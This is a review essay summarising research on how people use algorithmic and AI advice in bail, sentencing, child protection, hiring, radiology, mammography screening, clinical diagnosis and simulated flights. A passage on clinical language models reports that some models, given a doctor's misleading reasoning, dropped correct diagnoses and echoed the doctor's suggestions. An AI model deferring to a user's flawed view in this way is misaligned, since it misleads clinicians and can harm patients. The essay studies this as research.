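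Ben-Michael and colleagues found that giving judges a risk score did not significantly change the share of wrong decisions, whether the outcome was a missed court date, a new arrest or a new arrest for violence. They also found no sign that judges could tell which recommendations to override.

The PSA alone would have done worse than the judges, mainly because it was harsher. It recommended cash bail in 36% of cases, while the judges set it in 25%, and many of the additional defendants would have behaved well without it. How much this matters depends on how bad unnecessary bail is compared with a missed offence. For missed court dates, the judges were clearly better if one unnecessary bail decision was at least 1.63 times as bad as one missed failure to appear. For violence, a ratio of 0.35 was enough. The researchers could not conclude that the PSA was better at any ratio between 0.01 and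 100.

The researchers also gave the PSA's inputs to Llama 3, an open language model from 2024, and asked it to choose between release and bail. It too was harsher and less accurate than the judges. The test used an old model and gave it only a short list of facts about each person, so it is weak evidence of what a current model could do with the full case file.

*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports the final results of the trial. Among people with a score of 5 out of 6 for new criminal activity, judges granted release without cash bail to 45% when they saw the PSA and 58% when they did not. Yet 28% of defendants in the PSA group and 27% in the other group committed a new offence, a difference that could easily be chance. Missed court dates and days in jail did not differ significantly either.

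Danser and colleagues offer two tentative explanations. The PSA may have been poor at telling high-risk from low-risk people in Dane County, where the rate of missed court dates rose only modestly with the score. Cash bail may also have had little effect on behaviour. The researchers estimate that only about 5% of defendants would misbehave if released without bail but not if they had to pay. If so, even judges with perfect predictions could have prevented very little misconduct by deciding who had to pay bail.

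### The same tool in Utah

*Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) analyses another randomised trial of the PSA, covering 9,855 first arrests in four Utah counties. The judges were much harsher than the tool. When the PSA recommended release, judges set cash bail 80% of the time if they had not seen the recommendation and 72% if they had. Overall agreement between judge and tool rose from 42% without the recommendation to 48% with it.

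The PSA was harsher than the judges in Wisconsin and more lenient than the judges in Utah. In both places, seeing it moved judges' decisions a few percentage points towards its recommendations. Whether the move towards release in Utah was an improvement depends partly on how harmful cash bail is. The more harmful the researchers assumed it to be, the wider the range of conditions under which judges did better with the PSA.

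Imai and colleagues argue that a risk score gives judges only part of what they need, because it predicts what happens after release but not what bail would change. They sort defendants into four types:

- *Safe* defendants would not be arrested again with or without bail.
- *Preventable* cases would be arrested again only if released without bail.
- *Hopeless* cases would be arrested again either way.
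- *Backlash* cases would be arrested again only if the judge set bail, perhaps because jail cost them a job.

Preventable and hopeless cases are equally risky after release, so an accurate risk score is high for both, but bail helps only in the preventable ones. A "triage score" would estimate the probability that a case is of each type, although Imai and colleagues have not built one for use in court.

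### Most judges made worse overrides than the algorithm

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) reached a much less favorable conclusion about judges. They studied 37,855 cases before 62 bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. The city's risk tool recommended detention in about 16% of cases. Judges overrode 54% of the recommendations to detain and 12% of the recommendations to release.

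A judge may override the tool because she wants to release more or fewer people than its designers did, or because she disagrees about who is risky. To isolate the second reason, the researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For a judge who released 80% of defendants, they asked what would have happened if the court had instead released the 80% with the lowest risk scores. If the judge differed from the tool only in her preferred release rate, the two groups would contain the same people and have the same misconduct rate.

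The selective labels problem returns here, because some of those low-scoring people stayed in jail. The researchers made use of the fact that the court assigned judges to cases almost at random, so judges on comparable shifts saw similar defendants. Their method has four steps:

1. Take all defendants below a certain risk score.
2. For each judge, plot the share of this group released against the misconduct rate among those released.
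3. Draw a line through the judges and extend it to a release rate of 100%. The line's height there estimates the misconduct rate if everyone in the group had gone free.
4. Repeat this for other cut-offs, until there is an estimate for every judge's release rate.

Many judges released nearly everyone with a low score, so the researchers usually did not have to extend the line far. They then adjusted for chance, because a judge with few cases can look very good or bad by luck.

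They estimate that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better. On average, misconduct among the people released was 2.4 percentage points higher than it would have been under the algorithm at the same release rates. About 69% of judges did worse than they would have by picking people at random, although this figure is uncertain (standard error of 14 percentage points).

One comparison shows how poorly the judges chose. Among the people they released, 15.9% missed court or were arrested again. If they had released everybody, the estimated rate would have been only 14.7%. (The total number of offences would still have risen, because more people would have been free to commit them.)

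The law allowed judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, but they may have cared more about violence than about missed court dates. The researchers therefore weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society, and 91% of judges still did worse than the algorithm. They also repeated the analysis separately by defendants' race, age and education and by the seriousness of the charge. At least 74% of judges did worse in every group. When the researchers did not extend the line beyond the most lenient judge and assumed the best case for the judges, 87% still did worse.

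### What set the better judges apart

The better judges did not override the algorithm less often than the others, nor did they differ significantly in experience, sex, race, political affiliation or legal training. Police work was the only background that mattered, with former police officers 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group. The difference between judges was fairly stable, since a judge's results in the first half of their cases predicted their results in the second half.

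Both groups of judges used the facts available to the algorithm in much the same way, but they differed in how they used information in the case reports that the algorithm lacked. The weaker judges were harder on people who had no telephone number or lived out of state, although neither fact predicted misconduct well. They were easier on people accused of violence against an adult and on people whom court staff had marked as a particular danger, although both facts predicted misconduct.

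The weaker judges were also 10 percentage points more likely to set money bail, which requires a guess about what the defendant can afford. The better judges more often ordered supervision or treatment for drugs and alcohol. In a survey, the better judges gave more importance to mental health, addiction and money, and the weaker judges to demographic factors such as race.

Unrelated cases also influenced the weaker judges' decisions. After they heard the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while awaiting trial for something else, their release rate for other defendants fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts. The better judges' release rate barely changed.

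These comparisons are only suggestive, because the estimates for individual judges are noisy and nobody assigned judges at random to use information well or badly. But both groups had private information, and only the better judges gained from it. A court cannot easily identify those judges in advance.

### Why the two studies disagree

In Wisconsin the judges did better than the algorithm, but in the mid-Atlantic city most judges did worse than the algorithm. The researchers used different tests, so both results could be true even of the same judge and the same tool.

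Suppose that 10 of 100 defendants would misbehave if released. A judge sets bail for 20 people, including 4 of the 10. The judge makes 22 errors, missing 6 offenders and setting bail unnecessarily for 16 people. A tool recommends bail for 40 people, including 8 of the 10, and makes 34 errors, so the judge does better on the Wisconsin test. If the tool instead recommends bail for only the 20 people with the highest scores, and they include 6 of the 10, then 4 of the other 80 would misbehave, compared with 6 of the 80 the judge releases. The tool therefore does better on Angelova and colleagues' test. It ranked people better than the judge did, but its original cut-off was too harsh.

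The studies also differed in their tools, settings and methods. The mid-Atlantic city had developed its tool using data on local defendants and updated it several times. Judges there usually decided from a written report before a hearing of less than five minutes, with little chance to learn anything useful from the defendant. In Dane County, the PSA seems to have predicted poorly. The Wisconsin trial relied on fewer assumptions but had far fewer cases, while Angelova and colleagues had to estimate what would have happened if people who stayed in jail had been released.

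All the judges in Angelova and colleagues' study had the score, so only the trial tested whether showing it to judges improves their decisions. The studies therefore do not conflict on this question.

### Advice as cover against blame

A recommendation can change decisions without giving the judge any new information. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, shows this using a policy change in Kentucky. Judges there could already see whether each defendant was rated low, moderate or high risk. In June 2011, the state began recommending that they not set money bail for defendants rated low or moderate risk, while the risk calculation stayed the same.

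After a new policy recommended against money bail for low- and moderate-risk defendants, decisions not to set it rose by about 50% for this group, compared with the trend for high-risk defendants, who got no such recommendation. The policy also required judges to consider the risk rating, which some had previously ignored, and this may explain part of the rise. Albright estimates that judges had already been using the rating in about 80% of cases. After adjusting for the rest, Albright finds that the recommendation itself raised lenient decisions by 30–40% in cases just below the cut-off for high risk.

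She also looked at people facing minor charges who had no previous convictions, missed court dates or other risk factors. Any judge could see that they were low risk, so judges learned almost nothing from the rating. The share of lenient decisions still rose by about 15 percentage points.

Albright's explanation is that the recommendation protects judges from blame. If a judge releases someone who then commits a crime, some of the blame falls on whoever designed the recommendation, so leniency is less risky for the judge. Her results fit this explanation, but she did not measure fear of blame directly. Judges may also have taken the recommendation as a sign of what the state wanted, or followed it because it was the easiest option. Fear of blame also does not always determine the decision, since the mid-Atlantic judges rejected more than half of the recommendations to detain.

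The wording of a recommendation and the cut-off that triggers it affect decisions, as does the prediction itself. Two counties could use the same risk formula and reach different decisions because only one county labels a moderate score "release". Any study that introduces a prediction and a recommendation together measures their combined effect.

### When judges have other aims

People who override a risk score may have misjudged the risk, or they may have decided that something else matters more. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) studied the use of risk scores in sentencing in Virginia. Judges changed their sentences in response to the scores, but they departed from the recommendations in systematic ways. The researchers detected no gain in public safety or fall in imprisonment.

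Age explains much of the conflict. Young people are more likely to reoffend, so a formula gives them higher scores. Judges have long been more lenient with young people because they see them as less to blame. In simulations, following the recommendations strictly would have reduced imprisonment overall but lengthened the sentences of young people. An earlier, 2019 version of the paper also found that judges seemed to use the scores less over time.

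A sentence is partly a judgement about guilt, which the risk score is not designed to measure. If sentences are assessed only by reoffending, a judge who shows mercy to a 19-year-old seems to rely too little on the score. Sentencing is therefore a worse test of judges' skill than bail in the mid-Atlantic city, where the law gave judges a single aim.

### Child protection and hiring

Hotline workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. Since 2016 they have seen a score from 1 to 20 that predicts the family's future involvement with the child-protection system. A software fault caused the tool to show some wrong scores, which let researchers test whether workers would still follow it. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that workers were less likely to follow the tool when the score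 shown was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

Nobody had told the workers which scores were wrong, but they could read the allegation and look up the family's records, so they had other evidence to compare with the score. Defenders of human oversight hope for this kind of override. However, the study measured whether workers departed from faulty scores, not whether children ended up safer.

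*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) measured harm to children in a randomised trial where child-protection workers saw an algorithm's score for some reports and not for others. Children whose cases came with a score had fewer hospital visits for injuries. The workers did not simply follow the score. Notes of their discussions suggest that it let them concentrate on the details of the allegation. If that is right, a tool can help even when people often depart from it, and counting how often they agree with it would miss the benefit.

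In hiring, overrides look more like mistakes. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 firms that introduced a job test for low-skilled service work. The test rated applicants, and managers were free to ignore the rating. Workers hired with the test in place stayed longer. But among managers with similar applicants, those who made more overrides hired people who left sooner.

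If managers had used overrides mainly to act on good private information, those who overrode more should have had better results. Among bail judges, the number of overrides did not distinguish better judges from worse ones, so a firm could learn something from override rates that a court could not. Length of stay is only one measure of a good hire, though, and managers may have valued other qualities.

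### Overrides and disparities between groups

Human discretion can widen or narrow the gap between groups, and the field studies found both. In Wisconsin, Danser and colleagues found no change in racial fairness when judges saw the PSA. The PSA alone would have set unnecessary bail more often than the judges did, and Ben-Michael and colleagues found this especially pronounced for non-white defendants. Replacing the judges there with the PSA would have harmed the group that the policy's supporters most wanted to protect.

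In the mid-Atlantic city, Angelova and colleagues compared white and non-white defendants who were equally likely to misbehave. About a third of judges had a smaller racial gap in release rates than the algorithm, and the rest had a larger one. Judges who predicted misconduct better also tended to be fairer, so greater accuracy there did not generally require less equal treatment. After a shocking case, release rates fell mainly for non-white defendants, whose rate dropped by 10 percentage points.

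Even a lenient recommendation can widen the gap if judges apply it unevenly. *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019), an earlier paper on the Kentucky policy, found that judges overrode the recommendation more often for Black defendants at moderate risk than for similar white defendants. In New York City, too, judges do not follow the recommendations consistently across races, according to research by the Data Collaborative for Justice that Shang (2025) reports in *What's Happening in Pretrial Justice?*

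Child-protection workers in Allegheny County made decisions with a smaller racial disparity than their algorithm would have produced alone. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) found that the gap in investigation rates between Black and white children would have been 20% under the algorithm alone, but was 9% when workers decided. In interviews, workers described looking at the whole situation and making allowances for the tool's limits. Grimon and Mills found that giving workers a score narrowed racial disparities.

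Laboratory experiments can show how a risk score affects people's treatment of each group, because the researchers control who sees it. For *Disparate Interactions* (2019), Ben Green and Yiling Chen asked people recruited online to predict whether defendants would misbehave before trial. They report that participants who saw a risk score predicted better than those who didn't, but worse than the score alone. Participants also responded to the score differently by race, raising their estimates more for Black defendants and lowering them more for white defendants.

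In a later experiment by Green and Chen, published in 2021, participants had to decide whom to release as well as predict risk. Seeing a score made them give risk more weight relative to other considerations, such as the harm of jailing someone, and this increased racial disparities. The participants were not judges, and their decisions did not affect real defendants. But the experiment suggests that a tool meant only to improve predictions may also change which considerations people prioritize, an effect that accuracy tests miss.

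## What happens when doctors are given a second opinion from AI?

Doctors often make somewhat better judgements with AI advice, but some careful experiments have found no improvement. There is not yet much evidence that patients end up healthier. Medical studies also help explain why good advice can fail to help, because researchers can often test the doctor and the AI on the same cases.

### A more accurate AI that did not help radiologists

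Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, asked 227 professional radiologists to assess chest X-rays from 324 past patients at Stanford. The AI, a 2019 image classifier trained on about 224,000 X-rays, gave a probability for each of several abnormalities.

The radiologists always saw the X-ray. The researchers randomly varied whether they also saw the AI's predictions and whether they saw the patient's clinical history (the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results), which the AI did not use. Every radiologist worked under all four combinations. For each abnormality, they estimated the probability that it was present and decided whether to recommend treatment or follow-up. The researchers compared these answers with the average opinion of five experienced chest specialists, because most of the conditions have no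 definitive test.

By that standard, the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, but seeing its predictions did not improve their answers on average. Seeing the clinical history brought their estimates 4% closer to the specialists' answers.

When the radiologists could see the AI's predictions, the gap between those predictions and their own estimates shrank by 18%, so they had not ignored the AI. They had studied its track record and 50 examples of its output beforehand, and only 16% said afterwards that it was inaccurate.

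Average performance stayed flat because gains in some cases offset losses in others. Radiologists improved when the AI was confident that an abnormality was absent, and when they had been unsure themselves. They got worse when the AI was uncertain, and when they would otherwise have been confident that there was no abnormality.

### Two mistakes in weighing the evidence

Someone who uses new information correctly should not do worse on average for having it. The correct method is Bayesian updating, which multiplies the odds a person already believes by the strength of the new evidence. Here, the strength is how many times more common the AI's prediction is among patients with the condition than among those without it. Agarwal and colleagues fitted a model that allows for mistakes in this calculation:

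$$\text{final odds} = (\text{strength of AI evidence})^{b} \times (\text{radiologist's own odds})^{d}$$

A perfect Bayesian would have b and d both equal to 1. If b is smaller than d, the radiologist gives the AI's evidence too little weight compared with their own, which the researchers call *automation neglect*. In the best-fitting model, b was 0.26 and d was 0.88.

The radiologists also treated the AI's prediction as separate evidence, even though it was based on the same X-ray they had read and so partly repeated what they already knew. The researchers call this error *signal dependence neglect*.

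To see what each mistake does, suppose that 10% of patients have a condition and that a radiologist with the estimated values of b and d assesses two of them.

| | Radiologist's own estimate | AI's estimate | Correct final estimate | Radiologist's final estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient A: unrelated signs | 20% | 80% | 90% | 43% |
| Patient B: the same shadow | 50% | 30% | 40% | 59% |

For patient A, the radiologist and the AI noticed unrelated signs. The AI's estimate of 80% means odds of 4 to 1, which is 36 times the usual odds of 1 to 9. Multiplying the radiologist's own odds of 1 to 4 by 36 gives 9 to 1, or 90%. The radiologist raises their estimate only to 43%, because of automation neglect.

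For patient B, both estimates come from the same faint shadow. Suppose past records show that 40% of such patients have the condition. The AI's lower estimate of 30% should then make the radiologist less worried. But 30% is three times the usual rate, so a radiologist who treats it as separate evidence becomes more worried and raises their estimate to 59%.

In the model, automation neglect alone wastes good advice but does not make decisions worse. It therefore cannot explain why the radiologists did worse when the AI was uncertain, but the overlap mistake can. The researchers checked this by estimating how overlap changed the meaning of the AI's prediction in each assessment:

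- In 25% of assessments, ignoring the overlap made the AI's evidence seem weaker than it was. Seeing the AI reduced the average error by 0.095, on a scale from 0 to 1.
- In 52%, ignoring the overlap made the evidence seem stronger than it was, and the average error rose by 0.032.
- In 23%, ignoring the overlap made the evidence point the wrong way, and the average error rose by 0.042.

These changes almost exactly cancel out when weighted by their frequency, which matches the lack of any average effect. The researchers did not preregister this part of the analysis, so it is weaker evidence than the main result. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) also finds automation neglect, in an experiment where the AI gave a recommendation in words instead of a probability.

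Agarwal and colleagues calculate that if radiologists cannot correct these mistakes, it would be better to divide the cases between them and the AI. For one common finding, the best division would send at most about half of the cases to radiologists, mostly without showing them the AI's prediction, and leave the rest to the AI alone. If radiologists revised their judgments correctly after seeing the AI's prediction, many more cases would go to a radiologist who could see it. These results depend on the particular AI and radiologists studied.

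Radiologists may also respond differently after long experience with a tool. Goldsmith-Pinkham (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists across more than 100,000 scans as a hospital system introduced an AI tool that looks for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30% of the clots the tool flagged at first, but only 12% by the second year.

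Fewer rejections are an improvement only if the tool was right in those cases. Patient mortality did not change. Still, some of the radiologists' overrides look doubtful. When they diagnosed a clot that the tool had not flagged, 54% of follow-up scans within 30 days showed no clot, according to both the radiologist and the tool. However, treatment may have dissolved some of those clots.

### The Swedish mammography trial

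AI can also help by deciding which scans need more human attention. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, report a randomised trial of about 106,000 women who attended breast screening in Sweden in 2021 and 2022. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram, which is standard practice in Europe. In the other group, the AI had two roles:

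- It sorted the scans by giving each a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10.
- It marked suspicious areas on the image for the radiologists to examine.

ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) gives the numbers of cancers behind the main results.

| | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
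|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers detected at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers (missed at screening, diagnosed within about two years) | 82 | 93 |
| Share of these cancers detected at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The AI-supported group had a higher detection rate without more false alarms. An earlier analysis found that radiologists had 44% less reading to do, because AI replaced the second reader on most scans. Using only one reader for every scan would have reduced the reading by 50%.

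In the chest X-ray experiment, a radiologist could benefit from the AI only by correctly changing their mind. The sorting in Sweden could help by sending the riskiest scans to a second radiologist, even if no radiologist changed an answer because of a score. The scores were good enough to make this worthwhile. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* found that the software version used in Sweden gave the top score to 87% of cancers that radiologists had detected in past screening.

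The trial tested both roles together, so it cannot show how much each contributed. The new system beat the old one, but without a group in which the AI worked alone, the trial cannot establish whether there was synergy.

The rise in the share of cancers detected may also overstate the benefit to patients. With AI, radiologists detected 76 more cancers at screening, but only 11 fewer women had an interval cancer, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Random assignment should have given both groups about the same number of cancers, so without AI, many of the extra cancers would probably not have been diagnosed within two years, and a few might never have caused harm.

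*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* gives a more optimistic assessment, because most of the additional cancers were small and invasive but had not spread to the lymph nodes. Finding such cancers early can make treatment easier. Later screening rounds should show whether the AI-supported group develops fewer advanced cancers.

Other screening programmes have tested AI as an independent third reader. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes an earlier study in which two radiologists read each scan without seeing the AI's result. If the AI's risk score was high enough, the scan went to a joint review even if neither radiologist had flagged it. This keeps the AI from influencing the first two readings, but it does not reduce the amount of reading radiologists do.

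### GPT-4 and written cases

Language models can advise on a whole case instead of a single image. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known early trial. In late 2023, 50 American physicians had an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. Half could use GPT-4 as well as their usual reference sources, and the other half had only the usual sources.

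Physicians had a median score of 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. The estimated difference was 2 percentage points (95% confidence interval −4 to 8), which is consistent with a modest benefit or a small loss. GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92%, and the researchers estimated that it scored 16 points higher than physicians working without it. That estimate is much less certain (2 to 30 points) because GPT-4's score came from only three runs of the same six cases.

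The same version of the chatbot did help physicians with treatment decisions. *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* randomised 92 physicians between November 2023 and April 2024 and gave them five written cases with open questions about what to do next. According to *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, the physicians with GPT-4 scored 6.5 points higher (2.7 to 10.2) and spent about two minutes longer on each case.

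It is unclear why only one of the two trials found a benefit, because they differed in their cases, questions and scoring. Treatment questions may leave more room for useful suggestions, since a doctor can add a forgotten test or warning to a plan without giving up their own view, while changing a diagnosis usually means admitting that the first answer was wrong. The extra two minutes may also have helped, regardless of whether the advice was good.

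More recent results are also mixed. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports a dermatology experiment in which a language model made 46 physicians more accurate overall but also led some to accept wrong answers.

### Why doctors with GPT-4 scored below GPT-4 alone

Goh and colleagues suggested that the physicians may not have known how to phrase their requests, or prompts, to the model. The researchers had refined their own prompt over several attempts and included the full case in it, while the physicians had no training. Physicians who already used the chatbot more than once a month gained 5 points from it, while the others lost 0.5. This fits the explanation, but it is very weak evidence because the estimate for regular users ranges from −7 to 16.

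Prompting cannot be the only explanation, because physicians in the treatment trial benefited from the same chatbot. A follow-up trial, *From Tool to Teammate*, addressed the problem by giving clinicians a customised GPT-4 with built-in instructions for working through a diagnosis with them.

What a doctor tells the model can also make its advice worse. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) simulated conversations between doctors and AI models about 61 difficult published cases. When the simulated doctor's reasoning left out the correct diagnosis, the models became on average 5.4 percentage points less likely to include it. The drop was 30 points for GPT-4o, but Gemini 3 Pro hardly changed. Most of the newer models that spent longer reasoning were less affected by misleading input.

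The models also tended to repeat what the doctor had already suggested. Lopez and colleagues ran GPT-4o on data from the *Tool to Teammate* trial and found that it listed at least three of the same diagnoses as the clinician 8% of the time when it worked alone and 79% of the time when it was given the clinician's reasoning. A doctor could easily mistake this repetition for an independent second opinion. The X-ray experiment had the same overlap problem in a less severe form.

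Another possibility is that the physicians in Goh and colleagues' trial ignored GPT-4's output. All 22 surviving transcripts show that the physician used the chatbot, but the published scores do not show how often physicians saw a correct suggestion and rejected it. Better evidence comes from the chest X-ray experiment, which measured how little weight radiologists gave to the AI, and from the trial in Kenya described below, which found that physicians often failed to act fully on sound advice.

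The scoring may also have favoured the model. Each case offered up to 12 points for listing findings for and against three possible diagnoses, but only 2 points for the final diagnosis. A physician who left out an obvious finding to save time lost points, while GPT-4 could write a full answer in seconds. On the final diagnosis alone, physicians with GPT-4 had 1.4 times the odds of a better answer than those without it, although this difference could also be due to chance (confidence interval 0.7 to 2.8).

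Scoring is unlikely to explain everything, because stronger models have since beaten physicians on final diagnoses too. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) describes a study in which OpenAI's o3 put the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases. Twenty physicians did so in 16% of a 302-case subset. The physicians were unaided, so the study does not show how well they would have done with o3's help.

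Neglect of good advice has the most direct support of the three explanations, but Goh and colleagues' trial was not designed to distinguish between them. A better test would give physicians the model's complete answer to the researchers' prompt and record which parts they kept. If the physicians still scored far below the model, differences in prompting could not explain the gap.

### Language models in working clinics

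In a real clinic, the doctor also has to find out what is wrong with the patient, often in a few minutes. Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics in Nairobi, built a tool called AI Consult that automatically checks clinicians' notes during a visit, without needing a prompt. A green signal means it found no problem, yellow offers guidance on a smaller concern, and red warns of a possibly serious one.

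*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) studied 39,849 visits to these clinics. Physicians who reviewed the records found that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. Because the reviewers judged only the records, the next step was to test whether patients did better.

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports that trial, which ran from April to July 2025 and used GPT-4o. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and see patients on their own, to work with or without the tool. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 clinics. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included death and symptoms that had not cleared up.

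Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. After adjustment for the clinic and the clinical officer, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment mattered because the mix of clinics differed between the groups. One clinic supplied 23% of the AI group's patients but 9% of the control group's.

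Any benefit was probably modest. The researchers' best estimate was five fewer treatment failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more. NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* quotes one of the researchers, Bilal Mateen, as saying that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference, because treatment rarely fails in primary care.

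The clinicians' records improved much more clearly. In an expert review of 2,000 visits, the odds of an appropriate diagnosis were 74% higher with the tool, and the odds of an appropriate treatment plan were 71% higher. Part of this gain may reflect better note-taking, since the tool prompted clinicians to fill gaps in the notes that the experts graded. Neither correct antibiotic use nor the diagnosis of high blood pressure differed significantly.

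The experts also reviewed 1,000 red alerts. They rated 92% of the advice as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and 4% as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 20% of cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The experts considered the clinician's response justified in only 28% of cases. Some of the tool's potential benefit was probably lost when clinicians decided how to respond to the advice, and poor prompting cannot explain that loss.

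### How far written cases predict results for patients

A written case tests whether a doctor can reason from facts that someone else has collected and selected. It leaves out much of the work of a clinic, including examining the patient, choosing which questions to ask and making sure treatment takes place. NPR describes a visit in which a Kenyan clinical officer thought a four-month-old boy had a cold. AI Consult prompted her to check his heart because his heart rate was high. She heard an abnormal sound, and a specialist confirmed a heart defect. In a written case, the author would have decided in advance whether to mention that sound.

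A better diagnosis improves a patient's health only if it changes the treatment, the patient receives that treatment, and the illness would not have cleared up anyway. The Kenyan trial found a clear improvement in recorded diagnoses and plans but no clear improvement in outcomes. Higher scores on written cases are therefore a reason to run a clinical trial, but they don't show how many patients will benefit.

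The same caution applies to claims that AI should work without doctors. In August 2026, Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors argued in JAMA that once AI is consistently better than doctors at a task, having doctors correct it will probably make care worse. Medical Economics reports that they relied partly on the 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues and on a review of 52 clinical studies in which doctors with AI did no better than AI alone.

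The argument is plausible for narrow tasks where AI far outperforms doctors, and the chest X-ray experiment supports it for some scans. But the authors acknowledge that most of their evidence comes from simulated cases, and two of them have financial interests in medical AI. Some of the comparisons were also unfair to doctors. In one test the essay cites, Microsoft's diagnostic system was right about four times as often as physicians who had no access to colleagues, textbooks or the internet.

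## Why do people follow advice that is wrong?

Some people follow wrong advice because they never check it, and others because they give too little weight to the evidence they see against it. Some reasonably choose not to check, because examining every recommendation from a reliable tool can be a greater burden than its occasional mistakes. The records look the same in each case, showing that the tool was wrong and the person agreed with it.

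### The simulated flights

In 1999 the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published an experiment comparing people doing the same tasks with and without an automated aid. Eighty students flew eight simulated flights of about eight minutes each on a desktop computer. Their most demanding task was using a joystick to keep a moving target lined up. They also had to press a button each of the 100 times their aircraft passed a marked point on a map or a gauge entered its red zone.

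Half of the students had an aid that announced events and told them what to do. Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA, explains that the researchers deliberately made the aid miss six events and give six instructions that the gauges or the map contradicted. They had told the students that the aid was not completely reliable but that the gauges and the map were always right.

Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) reports that students with the aid missed 41% of the six events it failed to announce, while students without it missed 3% of the same events. These misses were errors of omission. Students with the aid also made errors of commission by following 65% of its six wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter of these students followed all six.

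The aid still helped overall, as the average number of correct responses shows. (The figure of "about 6" is not in Skitka's report but follows from the other averages.)

| | Events | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aid gave a correct prompt | 88 | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Aid gave no prompt | 6 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| Aid gave a wrong instruction | 6 | 2.1 | about 6 |
| All events | 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

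The aid led its users to make about 11 more correct responses where it worked and about 6 fewer where it failed. A student who always obeyed it would have scored 88. The students with the aid beat that score by less than one event, although they had spent more than an hour with gauges that were never wrong.

Overrating the aid does not explain the students' errors. They thought about 82% of its instructions were correct, when 94% were. Students who felt the aid relieved them of responsibility tended to make more errors of both kinds, with correlations of 0.44 for omission and 0.66 for commission. But they answered that question after the flights, so they may have been describing what they had just done.

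Professional pilots made the same kind of mistake in a simulated flight when a computer message falsely reported an engine fire. The researchers had reminded them beforehand that five other indicators of a fire were available. Nearly all the pilots shut down an engine anyway, although they later said that the message alone was not enough evidence of a fire.

### Attention moves away from the raw data

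Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed this research in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) and concluded that attention plays the central role. Pilots who would otherwise have to look at the gauges can rely on an aid instead, and other tasks compete for their attention. In the flight experiment, one of those tasks was a joystick task that ran continuously.

This explains errors of omission most directly, because nobody was looking when the event happened. It can also explain errors of commission, because a person may act on an instruction without looking at the gauge, or glance at the gauge without taking in what it shows.

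In Parasuraman and Manzey's model, these lapses depend on how the person, the situation and the system interact. A nurse who is inclined to trust machines may still check an alarm system on a quiet night. On a busy night, after months without a system error, even a sceptical nurse may not check it. High workload is therefore more a condition that worsens the other causes than a separate cause.

Parasuraman and Manzey also concluded that automation bias affects experts as well as novices, and that training and instructions cannot prevent it. Another of Skitka's experiments, with 144 students, suggests that the right training can reduce it. Students who learned about the two kinds of error followed 2.6 of six wrong instructions on average, compared with 3.8 after ordinary training. Neither telling students that they must verify every instruction nor displaying "Verify" beside each one had a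 significant effect. Pairs of students did no better than individuals.

None of these measures reduced errors of omission, which makes sense if attention is the problem. A warning can make people pause over an instruction in front of them, but nothing prompts them to pause when the aid fails to announce an event.

### When checking is worth its cost

Not checking can be a sensible choice. Suppose a tool recommends whether to approve each application for a welfare benefit. It takes a clerk 5 minutes to check a recommendation, and a wrong decision costs 5 hours of work to put right. Checking is worthwhile when:

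$$\left[\,p\,d - (1-p)\,f\,\right] L > c$$

Here p is the chance that the recommendation is wrong, d is the share of wrong recommendations that the clerk corrects, and f is the share of right recommendations that the clerk rejects. L is the cost of a wrong decision, and c is the cost of a check. The part in brackets is the number of errors removed per case minus the number added.

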